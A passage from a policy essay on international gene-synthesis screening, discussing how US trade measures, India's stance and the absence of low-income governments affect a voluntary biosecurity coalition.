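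American trade policy may make this harder. The US government is due to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, and the Treasury has proposed barring certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology, according to Legal 500. Washington has security reasons for these measures, but they could lead Beijing to see screening rules as another way to hold back Chinese companies. They may also weaken the commercial pressure that Mehta and Hopkins describe, since a Chinese supplier that expects to lose its American customers has less reason to meet American standards. China would find it easier to accept a technical standard that applied equally to suppliers from every country.

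India has also stayed out of the PSI, but the Hindustan Times article proposes that India provide affordable biosecurity services to laboratories at home and in poorer countries. India might prefer that to endorsing a text that others had written. It would have a commercial reason to take part and could help set the standards its own companies applied.

Many other governments may be absent because they have not yet considered screening, not because they oppose it. Zakaria and colleagues say this is often why suppliers in low- and middle-income countries have no duty to screen. Those governments would be good candidates for a voluntary coalition that offered them free software, training and a model law. Organisers should count a new participant only when its suppliers have begun to screen and its contact point answers a test call.
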